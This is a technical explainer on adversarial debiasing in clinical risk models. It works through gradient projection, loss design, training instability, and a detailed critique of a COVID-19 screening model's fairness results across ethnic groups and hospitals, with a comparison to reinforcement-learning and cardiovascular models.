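Developers who care only about missed cases can train the adversary on ill patients alone, which targets equal true positive rates. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, using an adversary that took a hidden layer as input instead of the prediction. Their model used US census records from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Training the adversary only on high earners did the most to equalize how often the model correctly identified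 high-earning men and women. The same was true for low earners when the adversary was trained only on them.

### The projection update

A flaw of the loss L_P − αL_A is that minimizing it can make the adversary more accurate. Some changes to the predictor improve its accuracy but also make the group easier to guess, and training will make such a change if the gain in the predictor's accuracy is large enough.

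Let g be the gradient of L_P with respect to the predictor's weights, and h the gradient of L_A with respect to the same weights. A gradient lists how steeply a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small distance η against it. With the simple loss, one step changes L_A by about

−η(g·h − α|h|²).

The product g·h is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If it exceeds α|h|², L_A falls.

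Zhang and colleagues prevent this by subtracting from g the part that lies along h. The predictor's weights then move against

g − proj_h(g) − αh, where proj_h(g) = (g·h / |h|²) h.

The rest of g is perpendicular to h, so it has no first-order effect on L_A. The step therefore increases L_A by ηα|h|² to first order, for any α above zero.

For example, suppose a predictor has two weights, and let g = (2, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the weights move by −η(1.5, 2), so L_P falls by 7η, but L_A also falls, by 1.5η. With the projection, the weights move by η(0.5, −2), so L_P falls by only 3η, while L_A rises by 0.5η. The predictor improves more slowly, but the update no longer makes the group easier to predict.

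The last term, −αh, is still necessary. With the projection alone, the update would never push L_A up, and Zhang and colleagues expect that random variation between batches would then help the adversary. The guarantee is also only approximate in practice. They trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step may not keep the right angle.

A small simulation from the same paper shows what a debiased predictor can learn to do. The protected attribute r is 0 or 1, and u is a measurement that tends to be higher when r is 1. Standard training gave roughly

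risk = σ(0.7u + 0.7r),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Deleting r from the inputs would not have removed the bias, because u carries some of the same information. Training for demographic parity gave

risk = σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6).

The predictor now uses r to subtract the group's effect on u. A clinical model that isn't given ethnicity, such as Yang and colleagues' model, can make this correction only to the extent that its other inputs reveal the group.

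On the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds between the sexes. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The false negative rate stayed at 45% for women and rose from 37% to 43% for men. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gaps nearly closed, but partly because the model wrongly labeled more women as high earners and missed more high-earning men.

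### The loss used for the COVID-19 model

Yang and colleagues use an adversary that can handle several groups at once. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns one score s_k per group into probabilities that add up to 1:

q_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j).

The hospital task has four such probabilities. If a patient comes from Bedfordshire and the adversary gave Bedfordshire a probability of 0.05, that patient's term in the average L_A is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0.

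They also change the predictor's loss to

L = L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A.

Yang and colleagues intend the middle term, L_P/L_A, to steer the predictor in the right direction at the start of training. They assume that L_A is small at first, because the adversary can identify the group, so the term is large. They write that as L_P falls and L_A rises, the term goes to zero and leaves the usual loss.

The size of a loss does not itself affect training, which depends only on the gradient. By the quotient rule, the gradient of the middle term is ∇L_P/L_A − (L_P/L_A²)∇L_A. The whole gradient is therefore

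∇L = (1 + 1/L_A)∇L_P − (α + L_P/L_A²)∇L_A.

The extra term strengthens both the push for accuracy and the push against the adversary, so its net effect depends on which it strengthens more. Dividing the second weight by the first gives an effective α, which exceeds the original α only when L_P/L_A is greater than α. Otherwise the extra term weakens debiasing relative to accuracy.

The published loss contains no projection, and the new term doesn't replace it. When g·h is large, a step can still lower L_A.

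#### Does the extra term fade to zero?

It does not, because L_A has a practical upper limit. In the training data for the hospital task, 73.8% of patients came from Oxford, 20.1% from Portsmouth, 5.5% from Birmingham and 0.6% from Bedfordshire. An adversary that ignores the risk and gives every patient these four probabilities has a loss of

−(0.738 ln 0.738 + 0.201 ln 0.201 + 0.055 ln 0.055 + 0.006 ln 0.006) ≈ 0.74.

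Knowing the diagnosis lowers this only slightly, to about 0.734. L_A can rise above 0.74 if the adversary predicts badly, but the adversary's training soon brings it back down. So even if debiasing succeeds completely, the extra term levels off at about L_P/0.74.

L_P doesn't reach zero either. Only 2.8% of the training patients had COVID-19, so a predictor that gave every patient a 2.8% risk would have a loss of about 0.13. A useful but imperfect predictor might reach a loss of 0.10, which would leave the extra term at about 0.14.

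The table gives examples from two moments in training, with α = 1 and invented losses. The first row follows the assumption that the adversary starts out strong. In the second row, the adversary predicts no better than it could from the shares alone.

| Moment | L_P | L_A | Weight on ∇L_P | Weight on ∇L_A | Effective α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, strong adversary | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.33 | 7.67 | 1.77 |
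| Late, adversary knows only the shares | 0.10 | 0.74 | 2.35 | 1.18 | 0.50 |

In the early case the extra term raises the effective α from 1 to 1.77, as its designers intended. In the late case it halves the effective α. Even if L_P fell to zero, the weight on ∇L_P would stay at 2.35 rather than return to 1.

The assumption about the start of training is doubtful too. An untrained adversary usually gives the four hospitals similar probabilities, so its loss is about ln 4, or 1.39. If the untrained predictor's loss is 0.69, the effective α is 0.79, and the extra term weakens debiasing from the start. The adversary would have to become strong before the term could help, but it receives only two numbers per patient.

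None of this invalidates the trained model, because Yang and colleagues measured its error rates directly. Late in training, their loss behaves much like the ordinary one with a different α and a larger step size. But a value of α that works with one loss won't necessarily work with the other.

### What skewed groups do to the adversary

An adversary that always guessed Oxford would be right 73.8% of the time, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how well the predictor hides the hospital. The loss is more informative, but large hospitals dominate it. If the risk score identified every Bedfordshire patient with certainty, L_A would fall only from 0.74 to 0.70, so training would penalize the predictor only slightly for revealing their hospital. A batch of 256 patients would include only one or two from Bedfordshire.

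Equalized odds makes the shortage worse because the adversary has to compare ill patients with other ill patients. The Bedfordshire cohort contained 144 positive cases, and about 115 of them went into the training set of 150,304 patients. The adversary can learn whether the predictor treats infected Bedfordshire patients differently only from those 115 cases.

Balancing the groups in the adversary's training data should improve fairness. In the Adult dataset, where 67% of people are men, Beutel and colleagues compared an adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women with one trained on the original mixture. The balanced data improved fairness much more on every measure and made results more consistent across ten runs, but it also reduced accuracy more. Training the adversary on just 500 people, 1.5% of the training set, was usually enough for a clear effect. Yang and colleagues cite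 the finding on balanced data and suggest that skewed groups may be one reason their own model did not reach equalized odds.

Balancing does not change what equalized odds means, provided that developers balance the groups separately among ill and well patients. Giving more weight to ill Bedfordshire patients makes them count more in L_A but does not change the distribution of their predicted risks, which the criterion compares. With four equally weighted hospitals, each would account for a quarter of an uninformed adversary's loss, so Bedfordshire would no longer be negligible. However, the adversary would train repeatedly on the same 115 patients and might memorize their peculiarities.

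A group can also dominate adversarial training because it is unusual. Pfohl and colleagues debiased a model of heart attack and stroke risk across six racial categories, including "unknown". Only 0.5% of patients in the unknown category had a heart attack or stroke during follow-up, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% in the others. Adversarial training mostly moved the unknown group's predicted risks towards the rest, and disrupted the existing, fairly good match among the other five.

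The COVID-19 data pose a similar problem, because 11.8% of the pre-pandemic patients had no stated ethnicity. Yang and colleagues kept these patients, and those labelled "mixed" or "other", to avoid losing positive cases. They acknowledge that such vague labels may have weakened the adversary.

### Choosing α

The predictor behaves as it would under standard training if α is too small, and can satisfy the adversary with useless predictions if α is too large. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025) used the method to measure forest cover from satellite images. In *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, they note that coin flips would meet their fairness condition. They tried several values of α and compared the model's bias with its overall error using cross-fitting, in which a model trained on part of the labelled data makes predictions for the rest.

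Published values of α vary widely. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) used 0.001. The default in Fairlearn, an open-source library, is 1. Zhang and colleagues let α grow as the square root of the number of training steps, reaching 100 after 10,000 steps. These values are not directly comparable, because the effect of α depends on the number and sizes of the groups, the two learning rates and the exact form of the loss. Developers therefore have to search for a suitable value on their own data.

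Researchers also need a rule for choosing a model, since the most accurate one and the fairest one will usually differ. Pfohl and colleagues ran 100 random combinations of settings, including α, for each protected attribute. They discarded models with an AUROC of 0.7 or less on the validation patients, then chose the remaining model whose risks matched best across groups. This is sensible, but it can give up a lot of accuracy for a slight gain in fairness as long as the AUROC stays above 0.7. Yang and colleagues describe a grid search over learning rate, layer size and dropout (the share of network units switched off at random during training), but do not list α among those settings.

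Any such search can pick a model that did well by chance. A model may have the smallest spread on the validation patients only because its errors happened to fall evenly among a few dozen ill patients in the small groups. The final test therefore needs patients whose data were not used to choose the model.

The random starting weights also matter. In Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026), *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, adversarial debiasing was so sensitive to them that the researchers trained the model from 100 different starting points and kept the run with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. They divided their 757 patients only into a training set and a test set. The best of 100 runs probably gives a better result than a hospital should expect from a new run.

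### Why training can oscillate or collapse

Standard training moves towards a minimum of one loss, but in adversarial training each network's updates change the other's loss. Suppose the predictor slightly overestimates group B's risks. The adversary learns to associate high risks with B, and the predictor responds by lowering B's risks. If it lowers them too far, the adversary learns the opposite association, and the cycle repeats.

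A stripped-down model shows that the swings can grow. Let w measure how much the risk reveals about the group, with its sign giving the direction, and let u measure how the adversary uses it. Set L_A = c − uw, where c is a constant. If both networks update at once with step size η, then

w becomes w − ηu, and u becomes u + ηw.

Each round multiplies w² + u² by 1 + η², so the pair (w, u) slowly moves away from the solution at (0, 0) as it circles. In a real model the prediction loss may counteract this, and smaller steps also help. Zhang and colleagues therefore shrink the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. Since α grows only as √t, the product of α and the step size still goes to zero.

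Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* logs one run on the Adult data with a growing α. At three successive checks, 50 steps apart, accuracy was 61%, 80% and 81%, and the model assigned 60%, 5% and 9% of people to one of the income classes. The demographic parity gap stayed below 0.004 throughout, so it did not reveal these swings. The example stops training only when the gap is below 0.03, accuracy is above 80% and the model assigns between 1% and 99% of people to that income class.

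The last condition guards against collapse, in which the predictor gives everyone the same answer. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, found this collapse when they used the method of Zhang and colleagues on the Adult data. When they allowed an equalized-odds gap of 0.02, the best model was 84.3% accurate. At 0.01, accuracy dropped to 75.4%, which a model can reach by ignoring the inputs. In the COVID-19 data, accuracy would not reveal a collapse, because a model that flagged nobody would be right 97.2% of the time.

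Begley and colleagues got better results by using the adversary to train only a correction to a finished model's output. This gave 83.5% at the limit of 0.01, but none of their corrected models met a limit of 0.005.

A weak adversary can also cause trouble. If it has stopped learning, L_A is high and the predictor seems fair, even though a better adversary could still identify the group. *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a cap on L_A to keep the adversary competent. In a test on a network that recognized blond hair in photographs, with gender as the protected attribute, ordinary adversarial debiasing reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.51 to 0.27, and the capped version reduced it to 0.08 with similar accuracy (91.3% and 90.8%). Accuracy and fairness also changed more smoothly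 during training with the cap. A simple check for any debiased model is to freeze it and train a new adversary from scratch on its predicted risks.

### How training can reach the wrong criterion

An adversary that is given the diagnosis may not use it. Zhang and colleagues found that their early models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and that increasing α gradually helped. They attribute the problem to local minima, solutions that no small change improves. Plausibly, the adversary first learns to guess the group from the predicted risk, before it learns how much of that connection the diagnosis explains. The predictor would then remove differences in risk that reflect different rates of illness.

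Training on the hospital data does little to make the adversary correct this mistake, because so few patients have COVID-19 that knowing the diagnosis lowers an uninformed adversary's loss by only about 0.5%. The choice of criterion still matters, because COVID-19 was nearly three times as common in the Bedfordshire cohort as in the Birmingham one.

Developers can also choose the wrong criterion by accident, since Fairlearn targets demographic parity unless they request equalized odds. In either case, they can't detect the mistake from L_A alone. They also need to calculate each group's true and false positive rates, and the share of patients flagged, on validation data. If the shares flagged converge while those rates move apart, the model is moving toward demographic parity.

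If adversarial training remains unstable, developers can also penalize the unwanted difference between groups directly. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) adds a penalty on the difference between two groups' average prices in case the adversarial part fails to converge. To target equalized odds in a clinical model, the penalty would compare the groups' average predicted risks separately among ill and well patients. Matching averages is weaker than matching whole distributions, but the penalty does not depend on how well the adversary has learned.

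## A COVID-19 screening model debiased for ethnicity and hospital

Yang and colleagues tested adversarial training on data from emergency patients at four English hospital groups, in Oxford, Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. They trained the adversary to infer the patient's ethnicity from the main model's predictions in one experiment, and the hospital group in the other. In each experiment, they also trained a network without an adversary for comparison.

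The model was meant to sort patients while they waited for the result of a PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus. It used six vital signs and 20 blood results, which emergency departments routinely collect soon after arrival. Patients it flagged would join the hospitals' "amber" pathway for possible COVID-19, and the rest would join the "green" one.

### Patients, controls and threshold

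All the training data for the ethnicity experiment came from Oxford. The infected patients were the 701 who tested positive in the first wave. The researchers matched each of them by age with 20 controls from a pool of 114,957 patients seen before the pandemic, so about 5% of the training patients had COVID-19. The infected patients were older than those in the pool (typically 72, compared with 60), and many blood results change with age, so without age matching the model could have learned to detect old age instead of infection.

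The records used seven ethnic categories: White, South Asian, Black, Chinese, mixed, other and not stated. About a quarter of the infected training patients were recorded as mixed, other, not stated or Chinese (a small group that the published table merges with "other"). The adversary therefore had to learn partly from categories with no clear link to ancestry.

After training, the researchers set the decision threshold so that the model would detect 90% of infected patients. They chose this figure to beat rapid lateral flow tests, which had detected 56.9% of cases among Oxford admissions, and PCR, which detects an estimated 80 to 90%. The comparison with PCR isn't valid because PCR results supplied the labels, so a model that flags 90% of PCR-positive patients may still miss the infections that PCR missed.

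### Results for ethnicity

The four test cohorts contained 72,223 patients, 4,600 of them infected. The Oxford cohort came from the second wave, so it tested the model at the same hospitals later in time. The other three groups had supplied no training data. Each table cell gives the plain network's figure first and the adversarial model's second.

| Test cohort | Infected | True positive spread | False positive spread | AUROC |
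|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 2,012 | 0.0387 → 0.0224 | 0.0574 → 0.0539 | 0.866 → 0.867 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 0.0490 → 0.0480 | 0.0361 → 0.0361 | 0.867 → 0.857 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 0.0985 → 0.0975 | 0.0510 → 0.0387 | 0.867 → 0.864 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 0.0964 → 0.0954 | 0.1039 → 0.0970 | 0.894 → 0.894 |

The true positive spread fell by 42% at Oxford but by only 1% or 2% at the three held-out groups. If we take these figures at face value, the adversary made detection rates more equal almost exclusively at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The false positive spread fell by 24% at Birmingham and by 6% or 7% at Oxford and Bedfordshire, and did not change at Portsmouth.

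Debiasing lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. Specificity varied more. The article reports it as a range across the two models: 0.682 to 0.710 at Oxford, 0.627 to 0.672 at Portsmouth, 0.680 to 0.716 at Birmingham and 0.818 to 0.822 at Bedfordshire. At Portsmouth, one model therefore produced 45 more false positives per 1,000 uninfected patients than the other.

These ranges also show a hospital bias that the ethnicity adversary was not designed to remove. With the same threshold at every site, the model wrongly flagged about 18% of uninfected patients at Bedfordshire and 33% to 37% at Portsmouth. Yang and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each site.

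The researchers also report negative predictive values above 0.98, but a model that labelled every patient at Birmingham negative would score 0.957. At Bedfordshire, where infection was more common, the published sensitivity and specificity imply a value of about 0.975.

They also found that the adversary significantly changed the predicted risks in every cohort (p < 0.0001). In cohorts this large, almost any retrained network would produce a significant difference, so the test isn't evidence that the predictions became fairer.

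Choices in preparing the data may matter more for accuracy than the adversary. *Algorithmic Fairness and Bias Mitigation for Clinical Machine Learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2022) reported an earlier version of both experiments on the same patients. That version added synthetic infected patients, created by interpolating between real ones, and removed ambiguous records. In the hospital experiment, its AUROC was 0.818 with and without the adversary. The published article doesn't mention the synthetic patients and reports AUROCs of 0.902 and 0.905.

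### How far one patient moves the spread

The spread gives a category with two infected patients as much weight as one with a thousand. The problem is worst at Bedfordshire. The article doesn't report how its 144 infected patients were divided among the ethnic categories, but assuming infection was equally common in all of them gives a rough estimate.

| Category | Patients at Bedfordshire | Infected, estimated |
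|---|---|---|
| White | 1,024 | 125 |
| South Asian | 71 | 9 |
| Black | 36 | 4 |
| Other | 29 | 4 |
| Mixed | 13 | 2 |

The Chinese and "not stated" categories together contained only a handful of patients, probably no more than one of them infected. A category with no infected patients has no true positive rate, so the published spread may leave out one or both categories.

Suppose the model detected 106 of the 125 infected White patients, 8 of the 9 South Asian patients, 3 of the 4 Black patients, 3 of the 4 in the "other" category and both of the mixed patients. That makes 122 of 144, which matches the lower of the two published sensitivities, 0.847. The spread would be 0.094, close to the published figures. Now change the result for one patient at a time:

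- If the model detects one more White patient, the spread changes by about 0.0001.
- If it misses one of the two mixed patients, the spread rises to 0.135.
- If it misses one more patient in the "other" category, the spread rises to 0.169.

The published improvement at Bedfordshire was 0.001. The two models' sensitivities there, 0.847 and 0.854, correspond to 122 and 123 detected patients.

The larger fall at Oxford is also sensitive to single patients' results. By the same method, the Oxford cohort had about 39 infected South Asian patients, 25 Black, 14 mixed and 4 or 5 Chinese. If every other category had a true positive rate of 0.86, detecting 12 of the 14 mixed patients instead of 11 would cut the spread from 0.026 to 0.001, a larger fall than the published 0.016.

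It isn't clear that the plain network had unequal true positive rates. If all the categories at Bedfordshire had the same underlying rate of 0.85, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 0.15, which is more than the published 0.096. At Oxford, chance would typically produce a spread of 0.05 to 0.08, depending on whether Chinese patients form a separate category, and the published figure is 0.039. The test was therefore too small to show that the adversary removed a difference.

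The two models share much of this chance error, so a paired comparison might detect a real improvement even when each spread is unreliable. The researchers could resample the test patients with replacement many times, calculate both spreads each time, and count how often the adversarial model had the smaller one. They published 95% confidence intervals for AUROC, sensitivity and specificity, but not for the spreads or the change in them.

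Rounding adds further uncertainty. All 20 published spreads, including the four from the hospital experiment, are square roots of numbers with four decimal places. For example, 0.0490 is the square root of 0.0024, and 0.0480 is the square root of 0.0023. Only about one in eight values in this range is such a root, so the researchers almost certainly rounded each variance before taking its square root. The improvement at Portsmouth is therefore one unit in the last decimal place of the variance, and the true change in the spread could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.002.

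False positive rates are more reliable, because most patients were uninfected. At Oxford, the plain network's false positive spread of 0.057 is roughly twice what chance would produce, so the ethnic groups probably did differ. The adversary removed only about a sixteenth of that spread. The fall at Birmingham, from 0.051 to 0.039, is the most encouraging result in the experiment. Birmingham was the most ethnically diverse of the four hospital groups, with about 1,300 uninfected South Asian patients and 460 uninfected Black patients. Even there, one of the roughly 40 uninfected Chinese patients could change the spread by up to 0.009.

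### What the vague categories do to the measure

The "mixed" and "other" categories are small, so their error rates vary widely by chance, which tends to increase the spread. The "not stated" category, which contained 18% of the Oxford test patients and 22% of those at Portsmouth, has the opposite effect. These patients probably came from all the other groups, so their error rates are likely to be close to the average. Adding a seventh category whose rate equals the average of the other six lowers the spread by 7%, without changing how the model treats anyone.

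Keeping the vague categories for training was reasonable because cases were scarce. But the researchers could have left these categories out of the fairness measure, or reported the spread with and without them. Three of the seven categories are not ethnic groups, so a low spread across all seven is hard to interpret as fairness between ethnic groups.

### Results for hospital

For the hospital experiment, the researchers pooled all the records and split them at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The test set contained 37,577 patients, 1,052 of them infected. The true positive spread across the four hospital groups fell from 0.0200 to 0.0173, and the false positive spread from 0.0529 to 0.0480. Accuracy hardly changed: AUROC went from 0.905 to 0.902, sensitivity from 0.876 to 0.878 and specificity from 0.760 to 0.758.

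All four groups had supplied training data, so the experiment did not test the model at a new hospital.

The fall in the spread of true positive rates is too small to interpret. Bedfordshire had only 247 patients in the test set, about 29 of them infected. Detecting one more infected patient there would raise its true positive rate by 0.034 and could move the spread by up to 0.015, more than five times the published improvement. Here too, the improvement reflects the smallest difference visible after rounding, since the two spreads are the square roots of 0.0004 and 0.0003.

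The fall of about 9% in the false positive spread is better supported, because even Bedfordshire had more than 200 uninfected test patients. But the pooled data included the pre-pandemic patients, who were all uninfected and made up 83% of the Oxford records. Oxford's false positive rate is therefore based mostly on patients seen before COVID-19, while the other hospitals' rates are based mostly on patients seen during the pandemic. Some or all of the apparent reduction in differences between hospitals might therefore be a reduction in differences between periods.

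Another weakness of the random split is that someone who visited an emergency department twice could appear in both the training set and the test set. Each record represents a visit rather than a person, as Yang (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Clinical Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis based on the same hospital data. The model might do better on patients it was trained on than on new ones.

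#### A misprint in the false positive formula

In the adversarial study, the formula for the false positive spread begins correctly, with each group's probability P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). With FP for false positives, TN for true negatives, TP for true positives and FN for false negatives, that is

FP / (FP + TN).

But the next line of the formula uses

FP / (TP + FN),

which divides the false alarms by the number of infected patients. At Portsmouth, this would give a "rate" of about 6, since false alarms there outnumbered infected patients by roughly six to one.

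The researchers almost certainly used the correct formula. If they had used the printed one, differences in how common infection was would have produced far larger spreads than those published. The thesis repeats the misprint, but it also gives the correct definition and some of the underlying rates. For one model, a weighted version of the decision-tree method XGBoost, the false positive rates were 0.349 at Oxford, 0.264 at Birmingham, 0.273 at Bedfordshire and 0.215 at Portsmouth. Their spread is 0.048 or 0.055, depending on the divisor. The printed value is 0.057, so a small discrepancy remains, but the wrong denominator would cause a much larger one.

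### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Four months later, much the same team published a comparison that included the adversarial method as a competitor. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, proposed to reduce bias with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its decisions. Their model looks at one patient at a time, predicts whether the patient is infected and receives a reward R:

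- R = +λ_m if the prediction is right, where λ_m is larger the fewer training patients share this patient's ethnic group or hospital.
- R = −λ_k if it is wrong, where λ_k is larger the fewer training patients share this patient's diagnosis.

In the Oxford data, White patients outnumbered Black patients by about 59 to 1, so the reward for a correct prediction was about 59 times as large for a Black patient as for a White patient. Uninfected patients outnumbered infected ones by about eight to one, so the penalty for a missed infection was eight times the penalty for a false alarm. A missed infection also ended the current round of training, so the model could receive no more rewards in that round. This method gives more weight to correct predictions for small groups, but it has no adversary, and the reward does not compare error rates between groups.

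The researchers changed the data as well as the method. They removed everyone whose ethnicity was mixed, other or unknown, leaving four ethnic categories. The training data still came from Oxford, but the uninfected patients came from the second wave instead of the years before the pandemic, and 11.1% of the patients were infected. For the hospital experiment, they pooled data from the four hospital groups, excluding the pre-pandemic records. They also added a task, predicting patients' discharge status from intensive care, using the public eICU database.

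The table compares the adversarial model with a plain network. Each cell again gives the plain network's figure first.

| Task and test data | True positive spread | False positive spread | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, Portsmouth | 0.066 → 0.050 | 0.028 → 0.014 | 0.631 → 0.595 | 0.875 → 0.865 |
| Ethnicity, Birmingham | 0.069 → 0.072 | 0.052 → 0.039 | 0.667 → 0.637 | 0.868 → 0.865 |
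| Ethnicity, Bedfordshire | 0.059 → under 0.001 | 0.039 → 0.045 | 0.803 → 0.779 | 0.912 → 0.912 |
| Ethnicity, intensive care | 0.033 → 0.040 | 0.037 → 0.027 | 0.600 → 0.637 | 0.847 → 0.861 |
| Hospital, random split | 0.022 → 0.022 | 0.065 → 0.045 | 0.676 → 0.642 | 0.891 → 0.882 |

The adversary reduced the false positive spread in four of the five tests, but the true positive spread in only two. At Birmingham, the false positive spread fell by about as much as in the adversarial study (0.052 to 0.039, versus 0.0510 to 0.0387), despite different training data and ethnic categories. This similarity makes the Birmingham result more credible, but the result is not an independent replication because most of the test patients were the same.

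At Portsmouth, the spread in false positive rates halved. But the cohort had only about 40 uninfected Chinese patients, 160 South Asian and 180 Black. With groups this small, chance alone would typically produce a spread of 0.04 or more, and both models' spreads were below that.

#### The cost in false alarms

Adversarial training increased the COVID-19 model's false alarms. At Portsmouth, it lowered specificity from 0.631 to 0.595, or 36 more false alarms per 1,000 uninfected patients. The confidence intervals for the two figures are only about ±0.005, so chance can't explain the difference. The adversarial model didn't detect more infected patients either. Its sensitivity was 0.879, compared with 0.890 for the plain network. The extra false alarms came to 30 per 1,000 at Birmingham and 24 at Bedfordshire, although the Bedfordshire estimate is less certain. More false alarms mean more follow-up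 tests, higher costs and more anxious patients.

In the hospital experiment, the plain network's false positive rate ranged from 0.192 at one hospital group to 0.372 at another, according to Yang. The adversary cut the false positive spread by 31%, the largest well-supported effect in either study. But the adversarial model raised 34 more false alarms per 1,000 uninfected patients overall, so the false positive rate must have risen in at least one hospital group. Part of the gain in equality may therefore have come from worse results for some patients. As before, all the hospitals had supplied training data.

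In the intensive-care results, by contrast, the adversarial model had a higher AUROC than the plain network and raised 37 fewer false alarms per 1,000, with almost the same sensitivity. Its false positive spread was smaller, but its true positive spread was larger. The adversary therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, possibly because it limits overfitting, though the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

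#### How the other methods did

The reinforcement-learning model had a lower true positive spread than the adversarial model in every test except Bedfordshire. In the hospital experiment, its spreads were 0.010 for true positives and 0.040 for false positives, the lowest of all the methods. The lower spread usually came with even more false alarms. At Portsmouth, its specificity was only 0.512, so it raised 119 more false alarms per 1,000 uninfected patients than the plain network did. Its AUROC there was 0.834, compared with 0.875.

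A simpler approach keeps standard training but gives more weight to patients from small groups. This did little to reduce the plain network's ethnicity spreads. At Portsmouth, for example, weighting reduced the true positive spread from 0.066 to 0.056 but increased the false positive spread from 0.028 to 0.035. With XGBoost, weighting made the true positive spread clearly worse at all three hospital groups, raising it from 0.133 to 0.214 at Portsmouth. However, the weighted network had the highest specificity of any method at all three hospital groups, including 0.725 at Birmingham.

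In the hospital experiment, the thesis also tests a network that is penalized for giving different predictions to patients whose internal representations are similar. The penalty ignores which hospital a patient attended, yet the spreads were 0.022 and 0.046, practically the same as the adversarial model's 0.022 and 0.045. Specificity was much higher (0.714 compared with 0.642), though sensitivity was slightly lower (0.865 compared with 0.882). AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was also higher (0.892 compared with 0.882). In this experiment, the adversary had no clear advantage over a method that ignored hospitals.

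### Why Bedfordshire's spread fell from 0.0954 to under 0.001

The most striking difference between the two studies is the adversarial model's true positive spread at Bedfordshire, which was 0.0954 in the adversarial study and under 0.001 in the reinforcement-learning study. This roughly hundredfold difference does not show that the method became that much fairer.

Much of the difference comes from removing the vague ethnicity categories. The plain network's spread also fell, from 0.0964 to 0.059, though it had no adversary in either study. The published sensitivities in the reinforcement-learning study are consistent with a total of 138 infected patients at Bedfordshire, so removing the vague categories removed only six infected patients. But those six had made up two or three categories, each of which counted as much towards the spread as all the infected White patients together. In the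 invented example above, dropping the "other" and mixed categories cuts the spread from 0.094 to 0.058 without changing any predictions.

The models also differed, because the researchers had changed the set of training patients. They may have changed the inputs too. The thesis, which reports the same hospital results, lists the same blood tests as the adversarial study but not oxygen saturation, a measurement whose error depends on skin tone.

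That leaves the gap between 0.059 for the plain network and under 0.001 for the adversarial model, both measured on the same patients and categories. Few or no Chinese patients attended Bedfordshire, so the spread there compares only White, South Asian and Black patients. A spread of almost zero means all three groups had nearly the same true positive rate, about 0.877. Four infected Black patients couldn't produce that rate, because the closest possible rates are 0.75 and 1. There must have been at least eight, twice the rough estimate above.

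Suppose there were eight infected Black patients, eight South Asian and 122 White. If the adversarial model detected seven, seven and 107 of them, its sensitivity would be 121 out of 138, or 0.877, and its spread would be just under 0.001. If the plain network missed one more Black patient but otherwise gave the same results, its sensitivity would be 120 out of 138, or 0.870, and its spread would be 0.059. These are the published figures for both models. The real numbers in each group may have been different, but a difference of one patient is enough to account for the whole improvement.

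## Other risk models built on patient records, and how stable their results are

Adversarial debiasing had been used in a clinical model before the COVID-19 screening model. In 2019, Pfohl and colleagues published a model of heart attack and stroke risk with adversaries that handled six racial categories and four age groups. Yang and colleagues were therefore mistaken when they wrote in 2023 that nobody had published research on the method in a clinical context, and that all earlier work had dealt with attributes that have only two values.

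### A cardiovascular risk model

Doctors use models of cardiovascular risk to decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Pfohl and colleagues built one from the Stanford records of 250,509 patients aged 40 or over with no earlier diagnosis of cardiovascular disease. During follow-up, which averaged just under three years, 3,388 of them (1.35%) had a heart attack, a stroke or fatal coronary heart disease. The inputs were about 200,000 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a record contained a certain diagnosis or prescription. They included whether a patient had had a cholesterol test, but not the result. The model also received each patient's race, gender and age.

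The researchers trained one network in the standard way and three more against an adversary, one each for race, gender and age. The table gives the standard network's figure first, then the adversarial network's. Variation is the standard deviation of the groups' error rates divided by their mean.

| Adversary's target | AUROC | Variation in false negative rates | Variation in false positive rates |
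|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.773 → 0.742 | 0.267 → 0.044 | 0.451 → 0.563 |
| Gender | 0.773 → 0.743 | 0.118 → 0.007 | 0.477 → 0.231 |
| Age | 0.773 → 0.694 | 0.347 → 0.043 | 0.927 → 0.522 |

False negative rates became much more alike in all three cases, but the race adversary pushed false positive rates further apart.

The gain in false negative rates may be smaller than it looks, because this measure depends on how many patients the model flags. If a model misses 50%, 60% and 70% of the ill patients in three groups, the variation is 0.14. If another model flags so few people that it misses 90%, 92% and 94%, the variation is 0.02. But both models detect ill patients in the worst-served group only 60% as often as in the best-served group.

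Something similar may have happened here. Pfohl and colleagues counted errors at a threshold of 7.5%, which they took from statin guidelines. Those guidelines use ten-year risk, so 7.5% is a high threshold for a model that predicts events over about three years. If adversarial training pulled the predictions towards the average of 1.35%, fewer patients would have reached the threshold and all the false negative rates would have moved towards 1. The published tables give the variation in these rates but not the rates themselves, so they don't show whether this happened.

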